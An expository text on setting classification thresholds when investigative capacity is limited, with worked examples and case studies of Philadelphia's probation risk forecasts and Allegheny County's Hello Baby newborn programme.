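Fraiman and Fraiman (2026) prove in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* that an organisation that can flag only a fixed share of cases finds the most true cases by ranking them by their true probability and flagging from the top until it reaches that share. They compare this result to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the test most likely to detect a real effect for a given rate of false alarms. Their objective counts only the true cases found, so their rule has no cost threshold and always fills capacity. In their experiments, a classifier did better when they built the capacity limit into its training than when they trained it normally and moved the cut-off afterwards. Building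 in the limit can help only when the model's ranking is imperfect, because ranking by the true probabilities is already optimal.

*Operationalizing Fairness* accounts for the costs of errors and uses the higher of the cost-based threshold and the capacity threshold. In its experiments with capacity for 25% of cases, the capacity threshold was higher in 80.8% of 9,000 combinations of data, model and weights for the different harms. This share was 98.7% with capacity for 10% of cases and 42.1% with capacity for 40%. It also depended heavily on the weight given to missed cases, rising from 32.2% at a weight of 0.5 to 100% at a weight of 3 or more. Because these shares depend on the combinations tested, an agency has to compare its own two thresholds.

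The loss in those experiments also included a term for differences in recall between demographic groups. This term can go up and down as the threshold rises, so the higher of the two thresholds may not have the lowest loss the agency can achieve with its investigators. It does if the loss includes only the two error costs and the score is calibrated.

If an agency leaves the threshold at 0.10 and staff investigate 1,300 of the 2,500 flagged reports in no particular order, they will find about 322 real problems, compared with 440 if they investigate the 1,300 highest-scoring reports. Fraiman and Fraiman's capacity-adjusted detection rate measures the share of real problems found without ranking by multiplying recall by the fraction of flagged cases that staff can handle, here 77.5% × 0.52 = 40.3%. Staff can avoid the loss by starting with the highest scores, and they might do even better than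 the ranking if they know things about the reports that the model does not.

### The shadow price of capacity

When the agency has used all 1,300 investigations, the next report in line has a probability of 15%. One more investigation would avoid a loss of 10 × 0.15 − 1 = 0.5, or half the loss from a needless investigation. This avoided loss is called the shadow price of capacity. The table gives it for several values of K, with r = 9.

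| Capacity, K | Flagged | Next in line | Shadow price | Precision | Recall | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 40% | 3.0 | 60% | 15% | 6,200 |
| 500 | 500 | 25% | 1.5 | 48% | 30% | 5,300 |
| 1,300 | 1,300 | 15% | 0.5 | 33.8% | 55% | 4,100 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 15% | 0.5 | 27.3% | 68.1% | 3,750 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 4% | 0 | 24.8% | 77.5% | 3,500 |
| 4,000 | 2,500 | 4% | 0 | 24.8% | 77.5% | 3,500 |

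The value of one more investigation falls as capacity grows, because the agency investigates the riskiest reports first. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) proves a similar law of diminishing returns for programmes that screen people before helping them.

To compare the price with a budget, the agency has to express its error costs in money. If it values the harm of a needless investigation at $1,000 and that of a missed problem at $9,000, one more investigation in the 15% band is worth $500. The agency should pay for extra investigations that cost less than $500 each, up to the 1,200 cases left in that band.

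The shadow price measures the value of one more investigation. Health economists also calculate the total loss from a constraint by comparing a treatment's net benefit with and without it. In an example from *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations*, a shortage of pathology laboratory staff reduced the net monetary benefit of a test-guided treatment by £808,746. For the invented agency with 1,300 investigations, the corresponding loss is 600, the difference between total costs of 4,100 and 3,500.

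With K = 4,000, the agency has 1,500 slots left after it has investigated everything above the cost threshold. If it filled them from the 4% band, where each investigation has a gain of −0.6, staff would find 60 more real problems but carry out 1,440 more needless investigations, and the total cost would rise by 900, to 4,400. The agency should leave the slots empty or use the time for something else, such as spending longer on the families with real problems, which might increase the share of them that it helps.

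### Net benefit under a limit

Net benefit, as defined earlier, assumes that someone acts on every flagged case. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) uses the term realised net benefit for the net benefit an organisation can achieve with its resources. For the invented agency, net benefit is 411 per 10,000 reports with no limit on investigations and 344 with a limit of 1,300. It falls to 214 if staff pick the 1,300 at random from the 2,500 flagged reports.

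Singh and colleagues distinguish absolute constraints from relative ones. A hospital with only three intensive care beds faces an absolute constraint. If it can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, the constraint is relative. The hospital then recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive carries a higher penalty. An agency that can pay for overtime also faces a relative constraint. Suppose a needless investigation done on overtime counts as 2, because tired staff handle it worse. The gain from an overtime investigation is then 9p − 2 × (1 − p) = 11p − 2, so the threshold for overtime is 2/11, or 18%. With 1,300 regular slots, the next report has a probability of 15%, so the agency should not use overtime. With 500 regular slots, the next 800 reports have a probability of 25%, so it should use overtime.

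*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) simulated limited follow-up capacity at Stanford Hospital. The proposed tool estimated each new patient's risk of dying within 12 months so that doctors could offer high-risk patients a conversation about the care they would want if seriously ill. A palliative care nurse judged 29.2% of a sample of 178 patients suitable for such a conversation. The service admitted an average of 9.4 patients a day, so two or three suitable patients arrived on a typical day. If doctors have time for only one conversation a day, correctly flagging a second or third patient does no good.

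Jung and colleagues simulated 5,000 days for each of several daily capacities and found that limited capacity and early discharge could greatly reduce the model's benefit. Following up missed patients after discharge recovered some of that benefit, and was likely to do more good than adding capacity on the ward. The simulation counted only correctly flagged patients toward the daily cap. Conversations with wrongly flagged patients also take time, so the real loss from a shortage of time would probably be larger.

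### Counting staff time once

So far the cost of a needless investigation has excluded staff time. Suppose an agency includes it, so that the cost of 1 is made up of 0.7 for staff time and 0.3 for the burden on the household. A missed problem still costs 9. If the agency then uses the shadow price to decide whether to hire, it counts the same hours twice.

Suppose the agency with 1,300 slots is considering one more investigation of a report in the 15% band. The investigation avoids an expected loss of 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 and puts an expected burden of 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255 on the household, a gain of about 1.1. The staff time costs 0.7, so the agency is about 0.4 better off if it pays for the investigation. An analyst who started from the all-inclusive ratio of 9 would calculate a gain of 0.5, subtract 0.7 for staff time again and wrongly advise against hiring.

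The double count can also leave staff idle. If an agency has 4,000 slots and has already paid its staff, who have no other useful work, their time costs nothing extra. Investigating the 4% band then gains 9 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.96 = 0.07 per report, so the agency should fill the slots. With the all-inclusive ratio, the same investigations seem to lose 0.6 per report.

When the number of staff is fixed, the cost ratio should include only harms other than staff time, because the shadow price already accounts for that time. When the agency buys each investigation separately, such as from a contractor, it should count the fee for every investigation, including those that find a real problem. The threshold would then be (0.3 + 0.7) / (9 + 0.3), or 10.8%.

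In the utilities that Jung and colleagues used, a false positive cost $3,324 more than a true negative, and the whole difference was the price of the consultation. If salaried doctors held a fixed number of consultations a day, the hospital would not save that money by flagging fewer patients. Without the charge, a false positive in their model would cost no more than a true negative, and capacity alone would set the threshold. The utilities do not include the distress that a needless conversation about dying might cause a patient.

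Scarce staff and harmful false positives can lead to the same threshold for different reasons. *From Incremental Validity to Decision Utility*, on intelligence testing in schools, lists both very scarce capacity and very high costs of false positives as causes of an extreme threshold. An agency should consider the two reasons separately, because a staff shortage can end while the agency's view of the harms stays the same.

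### Precision and recall at K

When capacity is fixed, developers often report precision at K and recall at K. Precision at K is the share of the K highest-scoring cases that have the outcome, and recall at K is the share of all cases with the outcome that are among those K. Both divide the number of cases with the outcome in the top K by a number that doesn't depend on the model, so if two models score the same reports, the one with higher precision at K also has higher recall at K.

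Because only 800 reports are real, no model could reach 80% precision at K = 1,300 or 80% recall at K = 200.

*Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (2025) describes a competition to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. Because the blood tests that confirm the disease are scarce, the organisers scored each algorithm by how many true cases it placed among its top-ranked patients, so entrants did not have to choose a threshold. When several patients had the same score at the cut-off, the organisers broke the tie at random and used the expected number of true cases.

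Ties are common when a score has few possible values. With K = 2,000, the invented agency investigates the top 1,300 reports and has 700 slots left for the 1,200 reports in the 15% band, so no threshold gives a list of exactly 2,000. If the agency draws the 700 at random, it can expect to find 105 of the 180 real problems in the band, and the table's precision of 27.3% and recall of 68.1% are based on that number. It could also let staff choose, or use a second criterion such as the age of the child. Taking reports in order of arrival is simple but favours those that arrive early in the year or day.

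### When the caseload changes

An agency can fix the score at which it flags reports, the share of reports it flags or the number it flags. In an ordinary year, a score of 25%, a share of 13% and a number of 1,300 all give the invented agency the same list. The lists differ when more reports arrive or the reports become more serious. The table shows how many reports each rule would flag.

| Rule | 13,000 reports, same mix | 10,000 reports, twice as many in the top three bands |
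|---|---|---|
| Score of 25% or more | 1,690 | 2,600 |
| Top 13% | 1,690 | 1,300 |
| Top 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |

Only a fixed number of investigations always matches the staff available, but a report's chance of being investigated then depends on what else came in that year. With 13,000 reports, staff would investigate only 650 of the 1,040 reports in the 25% band. Precision would rise to 36.5% and recall would fall to 45.6%, although the model had not changed. A fixed score treats equally risky reports alike from year to year, but the agency has to find staff for however many reports reach it. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) describes the same problem in clinics. If the number of patients a clinic can admit does not grow with the number it screens, the best threshold changes as more patients arrive.

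When a tool flags every patient above a fixed score, alerts can rise even as the number of patients falls, as happened when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studied alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model before and during the pandemic. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* reports that daily alerts rose by 43% in the three weeks after a hospital's first COVID-19 case, while the number of patients fell by 35%. That is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. The patients may have been at higher risk, or the model may have become less accurate when the mix of patients changed, and the alert count alone is not enough to tell which. If the hospitals had flagged a fixed share of patients, alerts would have fallen by 35%, which would have been a mistake if the patients were sicker. Karandeep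 Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond to alerts.

Agencies usually have to decide on each case before seeing the whole year's cases, but they can estimate the capacity threshold from past scores. If there is capacity for 13% of cases, the threshold is the score that 13% of recent cases reached. *Operationalizing Fairness* sets the threshold on one dataset and applies it to another, where the share flagged can differ slightly from the target. An agency that can hold a report for a few days can smooth out busy and quiet periods, but a hospital often can't because the patient will have gone home.

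### Risk and benefit

Ranking cases by risk sends staff where real problems are most likely, but this is the best use of their time only if they can help equally with every real problem. Suppose the invented agency can carry out 1,000 investigations, and its staff can solve half of the real problems in the 60% band, a quarter in the 40% band, where most are long-standing, and 80% in the 25% band. With r = 9, and assuming that a failed investigation of a real problem does no harm, the gain per report is 9 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 2.3 in the 60% band, 0.3 in the 40% band and 1.05 in the 25% band. The agency should therefore investigate the 25% band before the 40% band.

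| 1,000 investigations, ranked by | Real problems found | Real problems solved | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 365 | 190 | 1,075 |
| Expected benefit | 320 | 220 | 1,300 |

Ranking by benefit lowers both precision and recall but solves 30 more problems. An evaluation that reported only precision and recall would make the worse policy look better.

Economists have studied how to allocate a treatment with a limited budget. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), summarising this literature in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, describe the usual result as a threshold on the predicted effect of treatment, set by the budget. Bhattacharya and Dupas (2008), in *Inferring Welfare Maximizing Treatment Assignment under Budget Constraints*, applied it to subsidies for anti-malaria bed nets in western Kenya, using a randomised experiment. Allocating a limited number of subsidies by wealth,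 the presence of children and possession of a bank account raised use of the subsidies by about 9 percentage points compared with allocating them by wealth alone, and by 17 points compared with allocating them at random. They also estimated the smallest budget that would reach a given level of welfare. In *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026), the threshold applies to the gain adjusted for cost when treatments differ in cost. An agency whose investigations vary in length, as tax audits do, should likewise rank cases by gain per hour.

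The benefit of help is hard to estimate. An agency can learn about risk from its ordinary records, but it never sees the same person both with and without help. If staff chose whom to help, the people they helped differ from the others in ways that the records may not capture. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared ranking people by risk with ranking them by estimated benefit, using five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, smaller school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but benefits varied a lot among people with the same risk.

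Sharma and Wilder simulated accurate estimates of benefit by giving their models part of the outcomes in advance. Ranking by benefit then did much better than ranking by risk, even when they biased the estimates or the policymaker gave extra weight to helping people at higher risk. But the data that most of the trials had collected were not good enough for accurate estimates. The results therefore support collecting better data on who benefits, but they do not show that an agency could do better than risk ranking with its current records. An agency could collect such data with little extra work by choosing at random among tied cases and later comparing those it investigated with those it did not.

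Haushofer (2022) makes a similar distinction for anti-poverty programmes, where targeting the most deprived households is safe if everyone gains about the same from the help, but not if gains vary meaningfully. For example, the poorest households may lack what they need to invest a small loan successfully.

Some agencies can also help people without investigating them first. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* proves that the cases worth investigating then form a band in the middle of the risk scale. People with the highest scores get help directly, since an investigation would rarely change the decision, and people with the lowest scores get neither help nor an investigation. These two cutoffs resemble Pauker and Kassirer's pair of thresholds for diagnostic tests.

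### More staff or better prediction

An agency with money to spend could hire investigators or improve its model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two using the prediction-access ratio, which is the increase in recall from a small expansion of capacity divided by the increase from an equally small improvement in the model. Capacity is the share of the population an agency can screen, and the model's quality is measured by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that it explains. If the ratio is 2, the agency should expand capacity unless an extra point of capacity costs more than twice as much as an extra point of R².

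When outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions, the ratio is at least 1 if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is 3% to 50% of the population, and the agency can screen no more people than the group contains. Better prediction has its greatest effect when the model explains almost none of the variation in outcomes, or when it is nearly perfect and capacity matches the size of the target group. When capacity is very small compared with the target group, extra capacity is far more valuable than better prediction.

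Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then tested this on German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers. The target group was the roughly 15% of cases in which unemployment lasted more than a year. Their model had an R² of 0.15, typical for predictions of this kind. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment found 28% of the target group, and screening 25% found 56%. Precision was therefore about 42% at the first capacity and 34% at the second. To reach 75% of the target group, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers, 25 percentage points more than the group's share of the population.

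To simulate a better model, they shrank all the prediction errors in proportion. Starting from the actual model, ten more points of capacity generally raised recall more than ten more points of R². They also compared the model with a simple decision tree, small enough to print on one sheet. The tree had an R² about 5% lower and found 1% to 8% fewer of the target group, depending on capacity. An office could make up the difference by screening more people, and caseworkers would find the tree easier to understand.

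The comparison favours capacity partly because Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening someone outside the target group does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of help finding work, but much less so for an investigation of a family. Suppose a better model lets the invented agency split its 15% band into 300 reports with a 36% probability of a real problem and 900 with an 8% probability. With 1,300 investigations, the agency would investigate those 300 before the 25% band and find 473 real problems, 33 more than with the old model. The old model would need 220 more investigations to find as many. If needless investigations did no harm, the better model would be worth the same as those 220 investigations.

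With r = 9, the new model is worth much more than 220 extra investigations with the old one. Of those 220, 33 would find real problems and 187 would be needless, for a gain of 9 × 33 − 187 = 110. With the new model, the agency would also find 33 more real problems, but with 33 fewer needless investigations, for a gain of 9 × 33 + 33 = 330. It would need 660 extra investigations with the old model to gain as much.

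## Probation in Philadelphia: an agreed cost ratio and a limit on high-risk caseloads

Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department supervises people sentenced to probation and some people whom judges have released early from the county's jails. In the mid-2000s it supervised about 50,000 people, typically 150 to 200 per officer. Most visited their officer once a month for 10 to 15 minutes, whatever their record. In 2005 the department asked criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania to help it find the people most likely to commit serious violence. In 2006 the department's clients accounted for over 22% of the city's murder arrests and 16% of its murder victims.

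### A forecast of homicide

The first tool forecast whether a person would face a charge of homicide or attempted homicide within two years of starting supervision. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) fitted it to 30,000 past cases and tested it on 33,190 others. Among the 30,000 cases, 322 people faced such a charge, a base rate of 1.1%.

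Before fitting the model, the researchers asked the department's managers how bad each kind of error would be. The managers thought that missing a future killer would be very serious. They were not much worried about flagging the wrong person, because the main loss would be the price of extra supervision and services, which might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pressed for a number, the managers generally agreed that missing a future killer was about 10 times as costly as flagging the wrong person.

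### How a random forest takes in the cost ratio

The model was a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. To grow each tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of past cases and splits it using the question, such as whether a person is under 23, that best separates people with the outcome from the rest. It keeps splitting the resulting groups, considering a few randomly chosen predictors each time, until further splits no longer help. It labels each final group with the group's most common outcome. Each tree then assigns a label to a new case, and the most common label becomes the forecast.

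When only 1.1% of cases have the outcome, few final groups have a homicide majority, so the forest flags hardly anyone. Berk and colleagues therefore sampled homicide cases and other cases separately for each tree, which let them set the proportions. If a homicide case is ten times as likely as any other to be sampled, a group with one homicide case for every ten others in the original data has equal numbers of both in the sample. The majority label therefore changes at a real probability of 1 in 11, which is the cost threshold for a ratio of 10.

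The threshold is therefore built into the training sample, and staff see only a label. If managers change the ratio, the developers have to grow another forest. If the model produced a calibrated probability, they would only have to move the cut-off, as Elkan recommends.

Berk and colleagues wanted about ten errors of inclusion for each error of exclusion. The sample proportions did not translate exactly into that ratio, so they adjusted the proportions by trial and error. They ended with 1,764 errors of inclusion and 185 errors of exclusion, or 9.5 to 1. Ratios between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1 gave results similar enough that officials did not object.

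### The more accurate model

For comparison, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with the same predictors. These are the results on the 30,000 cases, with a row added for flagging nobody.

| Method | Flagged | True cases flagged | Errors of inclusion | Errors of exclusion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 322 | 98.9% |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 1 | 1 | 321 | 98.9% |
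| Random forest | 1,901 | 137 | 1,764 | 185 | 93.5% |

The logistic regression flagged two people, one correctly and one wrongly, so it classified 29,678 cases correctly, exactly as many as flagging nobody would have. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, a digest for officials, gives the same comparison by group. The forest correctly classified 93% of the people who did not commit a homicide and 43% of those who did, while the logistic regression correctly classified 99% and under 1%. However accurate the logistic regression is overall, it is no use to a department that wants to prevent homicides, because it flagged only two people.

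Of every 10,000 people in the test data, 104 had the outcome, and the forest flagged 43% of them, or 44. It also flagged 6.7% of the other 9,896, or 661. So 44 of the 705 flagged people were true cases, a precision of 6.3%, about six times the base rate. On the fitting sample, precision was 7.2%, or 137 true cases among 1,901 flagged people. Berk and colleagues give a slightly better figure, a little under 8 in 100, and call it an eightfold improvement. They seem to have divided the 137 true cases by the 1,764 false positives instead of by all 1,901 flagged people.

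As Seed (2009) pointed out in *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, the comparison is unfair to logistic regression. The regression flagged two people because its threshold was 0.5, while the forest had the cost ratio built in. To tell which model was better, the researchers would have had to lower the regression's threshold to 1 in 11 and compare the lists. They argue that the forest gains by picking up sharp bends in the data, such as a steep fall in risk between 18 and 30. That is a good reason to expect the forest to rank people better, but the published comparison mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the threshold.

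### Ten errors for one is not a cost ratio of ten

Seed's other criticism concerns the ratio itself. The managers said one missed homicide was as bad as ten needless flags. The researchers turned this into a forecast with ten times as many needless flags as missed homicides, which is a different condition. For example, at a cost ratio of 5, the invented agency's list with the lowest total error cost has only 2.4 errors of inclusion for each error of exclusion.

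With a cost ratio of 10, the Philadelphia random forest did worse on the test data than flagging nobody would have. It wrongly flagged 2,193 people and missed 198 homicides, for a weighted total of 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173. Flagging nobody would have missed all 345 homicides, for a total of 10 × 345 = 3,450. The forest wrongly flagged 2,193 people to find 147, so it becomes the better choice only when a missed homicide is at least about 15 times as bad as a needless flag (2,193 / 147 ≈ 14.9).

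Seed suspected that the managers' ratio was too low, which is the more charitable reading. The managers saw a table of outcomes with about 13 wrong flags for each right one and found the forecast promising. People who accept that many wrong flags are applying a ratio well above 10, whatever number they gave when pressed. The ratio is about 20 in Berk (2009), *The Role of Race in Forecasts of Violent Crime*, where the outcome also includes becoming the victim of a homicide or attempted homicide.

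The department set up a special unit for people at high risk of homicide, with fewer than 20 people per officer. Some of the people the forecast identified committed new crimes before staff could deliver any meaningful services, and two were shot dead.

### Three risk groups and a 15% cap

A forecast of homicide alone left people who went on to commit rape or robbery in the lower-risk group, so the department wanted a broader outcome for the tool that would assess every new case. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, describe the three groups it chose. High-risk probationers were forecast to commit at least one serious offence (murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime) within two years. Moderate-risk probationers were forecast to commit only lesser offences, and low-risk probationers none.

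After weeks of reviewing caseloads and staffing, the managers concluded that they could place at most about 15% of cases in the high-risk group, with 25–30% in the moderate group and the rest in the low-risk group. In an interview published by the National Institute of Justice, Barnes recalled a slightly looser limit, saying that the figure "couldn't go much above 15 or 18 percent".

The cap, which reflected limited staff, also helped determine which crimes counted as serious and over how long a period the tool forecast them. About 10% of cases led to a serious offence within two years, which left some room for people wrongly classified as high risk. If the department had counted offences over five years, the true cases alone would have exceeded 15%. Adding burglary and simple assault to the list of serious offences would also have increased the number of true cases.

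The managers again began with a cost ratio of 10. The resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than officers could supervise, and most of them would not have committed a serious offence. Ritter (2013), in *Predicting Recidivism Risk*, quotes Barnes's impression that practitioners reacted to such a model by saying they could not have 35% of the caseload on high-risk supervision. The researchers lowered the ratio and tried again. They built at least 30 forests, three of which went into use, and the third had a ratio of 2.6.

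The 2.6 is again a ratio of error counts. The model flagged 18,812 of the 119,935 cases used to build it, and 7,112 of those led to a serious offence, so it wrongly flagged 11,700. It missed 4,468 of the 11,580 true cases, and 11,700 / 4,468 is 2.6. Once the cap fixes the number flagged, the ratio depends only on how many true cases the model finds. If a better model had found 9,000 with the same number of flags, the ratio would have been 3.8, even if nobody's view of the harms had changed.

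Barnes and Hyatt write that the department deemed each false negative slightly more than 2.5 times as costly as a false positive. The ratio had fallen from 10 because the department had too few officers, and nothing in their account suggests that the managers had come to see missing an offender as less serious. In the terms used earlier, the capacity threshold was above the cost threshold. Among cases from 2001 that the third model rated moderate risk, 11% led to a serious offence. The cost threshold for the managers' original ratio of 10 is 9.1%, so under that ratio many of these people belonged in the high-risk group.

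### Three models in use

The 2001 cases could be used to test all three models because none had been trained on them. The table shows how each model's high-risk forecasts performed on those 15,088 cases, 8.9% of which led to a serious offence.

| Model | In use | Share flagged | Precision | Recall | Errors of inclusion per error of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2009 to April 2010 | 12.0% | 22.3% | 29.9% | 1.5 |
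| B | April 2010 to November 2011 | 13.5% | 21.5% | 32.4% | 1.8 |
| C | From November 2011 | 14.9% | 20.9% | 35.0% | 2.0 |

The department let the flagged share grow as it learned how much officer time a high-risk forecast took. Each forecast covered one case, and many people had several cases, so a second high-risk forecast for someone already on high-risk supervision added no work. Slightly under half of the high-risk caseload was in jail on any given day. An agency that sets its cap by counting forecasts can therefore easily underestimate its capacity.

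Accuracy across the three groups fell from 60.5% with Model A to 57.8% with Model C, which the managers accepted because they preferred to err on the side of caution. Labelling every case low risk would have been correct 63.2% of the time.

Model C looked much better on the data used to build it, with a precision of 37.8% and a recall of 61.4%. Each tree was tested on cases it had not seen, which normally gives a reliable estimate. But more than a third of the people in the data had more than one case, so a tree may have been built on one case and tested on another from the same person. Barnes and Hyatt suggest instead that the 2001 sample was slightly different. Either way, the 2001 figures are the safer guide. Barnes and Hyatt also report that high-risk cases were more than 13 times as likely as the others to lead to a serious offence, but that figure is an odds ratio. The probability was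 8.6 times as high on the construction data and about 3 times as high on the 2001 cases.

### Less supervision for some, more for others

The department moved nearly every client to a new officer, which took four or five months, and created separate divisions for the three risk levels. Staff soon disagreed with individual forecasts, often because the tool used only Philadelphia records and an officer knew of an offence elsewhere. Managers told them to follow the recommendation anyway, but adopted one standard override. Officers search other states' records for everyone on low-risk supervision, and anyone with a history of sexual offending moves up to moderate.

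The gains came from supervising low-risk people less. In a randomised trial, the department assigned 1,559 low-risk people to ordinary supervision or a lighter version. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (Kuchibhotla and Berk, 2021), which does not name the department, reports that the lighter version raised caseloads from about 150 to 400 per officer and cut office visits from 4.5 to 2.4 a year. Re-arrests over one year were effectively the same in both groups. By 2012, according to Barnes and Hyatt, the department was handling a caseload 28% larger with 15% fewer staff, and its chief said this would have been impossible without the forecasts.

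A second trial, of men forecast to be high risk, had a worse result. Hyatt and Barnes (2015), in *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime*, randomly assigned 832 men to intensive supervision or to a much less restrictive kind. Neither the men nor their officers knew of the experiment, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that reviews such programmes. Within a year, 40.5% of the intensive group and 41.6% of the other group faced a new charge, and the researchers found no difference for violent or serious offences either. In the intensive group, the share who stopped reporting and had a warrant issued against them was 11.2 percentage points higher, and the share who spent time in jail was 12.3 percentage points higher.

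This undermines the cost ratio more than any argument about its size does. As at the invented agency, the ratio shrinks when staff can help a smaller share of real cases, and if intensive supervision prevents no crime, no threshold justifies assigning people to it to prevent crime. The trial does not rule out a small effect, or a larger one from a different kind of supervision. Hyatt and Barnes suggest combining supervision with treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The department told the city council that by 2016 its division for the highest-risk clients offered that therapy alongside weekly contacts (McFillin, 2016, *Innovation at the Philadelphia APPD*).

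### Objections

The trial is also relevant to the burden on people the tool flags wrongly. Closer supervision detects more missed appointments and failed drug tests, and these can lead to jail, but the managers had treated the burden mainly as a cost in services. In the 2001 cases, 79% of the people Model C flagged did not commit a serious offence within two years.

Barnes and Hyatt reply that many of these errors were only premature forecasts, since about 45% of the high-risk group had committed a serious offence within eight years. But more than half had not, and a forecast of what someone will do in year seven is a weak reason to watch them closely in year one. Barnes also thinks that putting everyone through the same model is far more equitable than leaving the decision to an officer who might take a dislike to someone. This is a good argument against officers' discretion, but it doesn't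 show that close supervision is worthwhile.

Race was a predictor in the homicide forecast. Removing it raised forecasting error by 2%, and Berk and colleagues wrote that citizens or their leaders could reasonably accept that loss to make the process more legitimate. The three later models left race out, but Model C used ZIP codes, which can stand in for race in a city as segregated as Philadelphia. It flagged more than a quarter of cases from one part of West Philadelphia. Even without race and ZIP codes, a single threshold would flag more people in any group with a higher base rate, a problem that arises again in Allegheny County.

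The department later dropped ZIP codes from the tool, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How computers are predicting crime* (2017). Berk told the newspaper that leaving out predictive factors would mean more homicides and robberies. Defence lawyers objected to other predictors, and one said that counting stays in the city's jails was unfair to poor people. The department would not publish the list of factors or its annual assessments of the tool, and the head of the city's public defenders said she did not know which factors it used. Berk, who had defended statistical forecasts in 2009 as "transparent and debatable", thought the secrecy was a mistake.

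The secrecy became an issue again when Pennsylvania was planning a risk assessment for sentencing. The plan would have sent some defendants to the county probation department's assessment, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that this was especially controversial in Philadelphia, where that assessment was a "black box". Kuchibhotla and Berk wrote in April 2021 that a department they did not name had retrained its tool twice and was considering a major revision. Their demonstration used 17 predictors, excluding race and ZIP code, and a cost ratio of 5 for classifying a future violent offender as someone who would not be arrested. It flagged 17% of cases as violent, and 31% of those flags were correct. That June, an editorial in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) said probation was still using a secret algorithm to identify risk.

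## Support for newborns in Allegheny County: a fixed share of places

Hello Baby is a voluntary programme for families with newborns in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county set aside the programme's most intensive support for 5% of births, so the threshold is the lowest score among the riskiest 5%. The developers published no cost ratio. Philadelphia's managers, by contrast, started with a cost ratio and lowered it when the model flagged more people than officers could supervise.

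The programme began in September 2020. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) describes the problem it was meant to address. Only about 15% of the roughly 13,000 children born in the county each year received any preventive service, and most families in home-visiting programmes did not have high needs. In over half of the cases where abuse or neglect killed or nearly killed a child, nobody had previously reported the family to child protection.

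Hello Baby has three tiers:

- Universal: every family can use a website, a support line and a texting service.
- Family Support: outreach workers from neighbourhood Family Centers contact the family and help it find services.
- Priority: a social worker and a family engagement specialist offer help until the child turns three, with anything from formula to avoiding eviction.

Parents can refer themselves, and hospitals and doctors can refer them, but most places in the upper two tiers go to families selected by a model. The model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home and place the child in foster care before age three. Of 52,520 children born between 2012 and 2015, 952 had this outcome, a base rate of 1.8%. The developers used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of less useful predictors to zero, which left 59 of the 459 candidate predictors.

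The county sorts births by estimated risk into 20 bands of equal size. *Hello Baby Ethical Review* (Daro, 2019), which the county commissioned, reports that band 20 goes to Priority and bands 15 to 19 go to Family Support. The cut-off at band 20 is a capacity threshold, expressed as a share of births (5%). Only the order of the families matters, so the model does not have to be calibrated. Daro notes that some similar tools elsewhere have looser cut-offs where there are more places. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that intensive services are scarce because they are expensive, but they do not explain why the share is 5% rather than 4% or 8%.

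### Results on 13,155 births

The developers tested the model on 13,155 births that they had not used to fit it. They kept siblings together, so no family appeared in both the fitting data and the test data. Such overlap may have been a problem in Philadelphia. The removal counts below are calculated from the developers' percentages.

| Tier | Births | Share of births | Removals | Precision | Share of all removals |
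|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 662 | 5.0% | 132 | 20.0% | 54.1% |
| Family Support | 3,204 | 24.4% | 104 | 3.2% | 42.6% |
| Universal | 9,289 | 70.6% | 8 | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| All | 13,155 | 100% | 244 | 1.9% | 100% |

So the Priority tier has a recall of 54.1%. The upper two tiers together have a recall of 96.7% and a precision of 6.1%.

The developers also tried simpler ways to fill about 5% of places, including choosing at random among families on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, and choosing teenage mothers. Based on the relative risks they report, either rule would have had a precision of 5% to 6% and a recall of about 14%.

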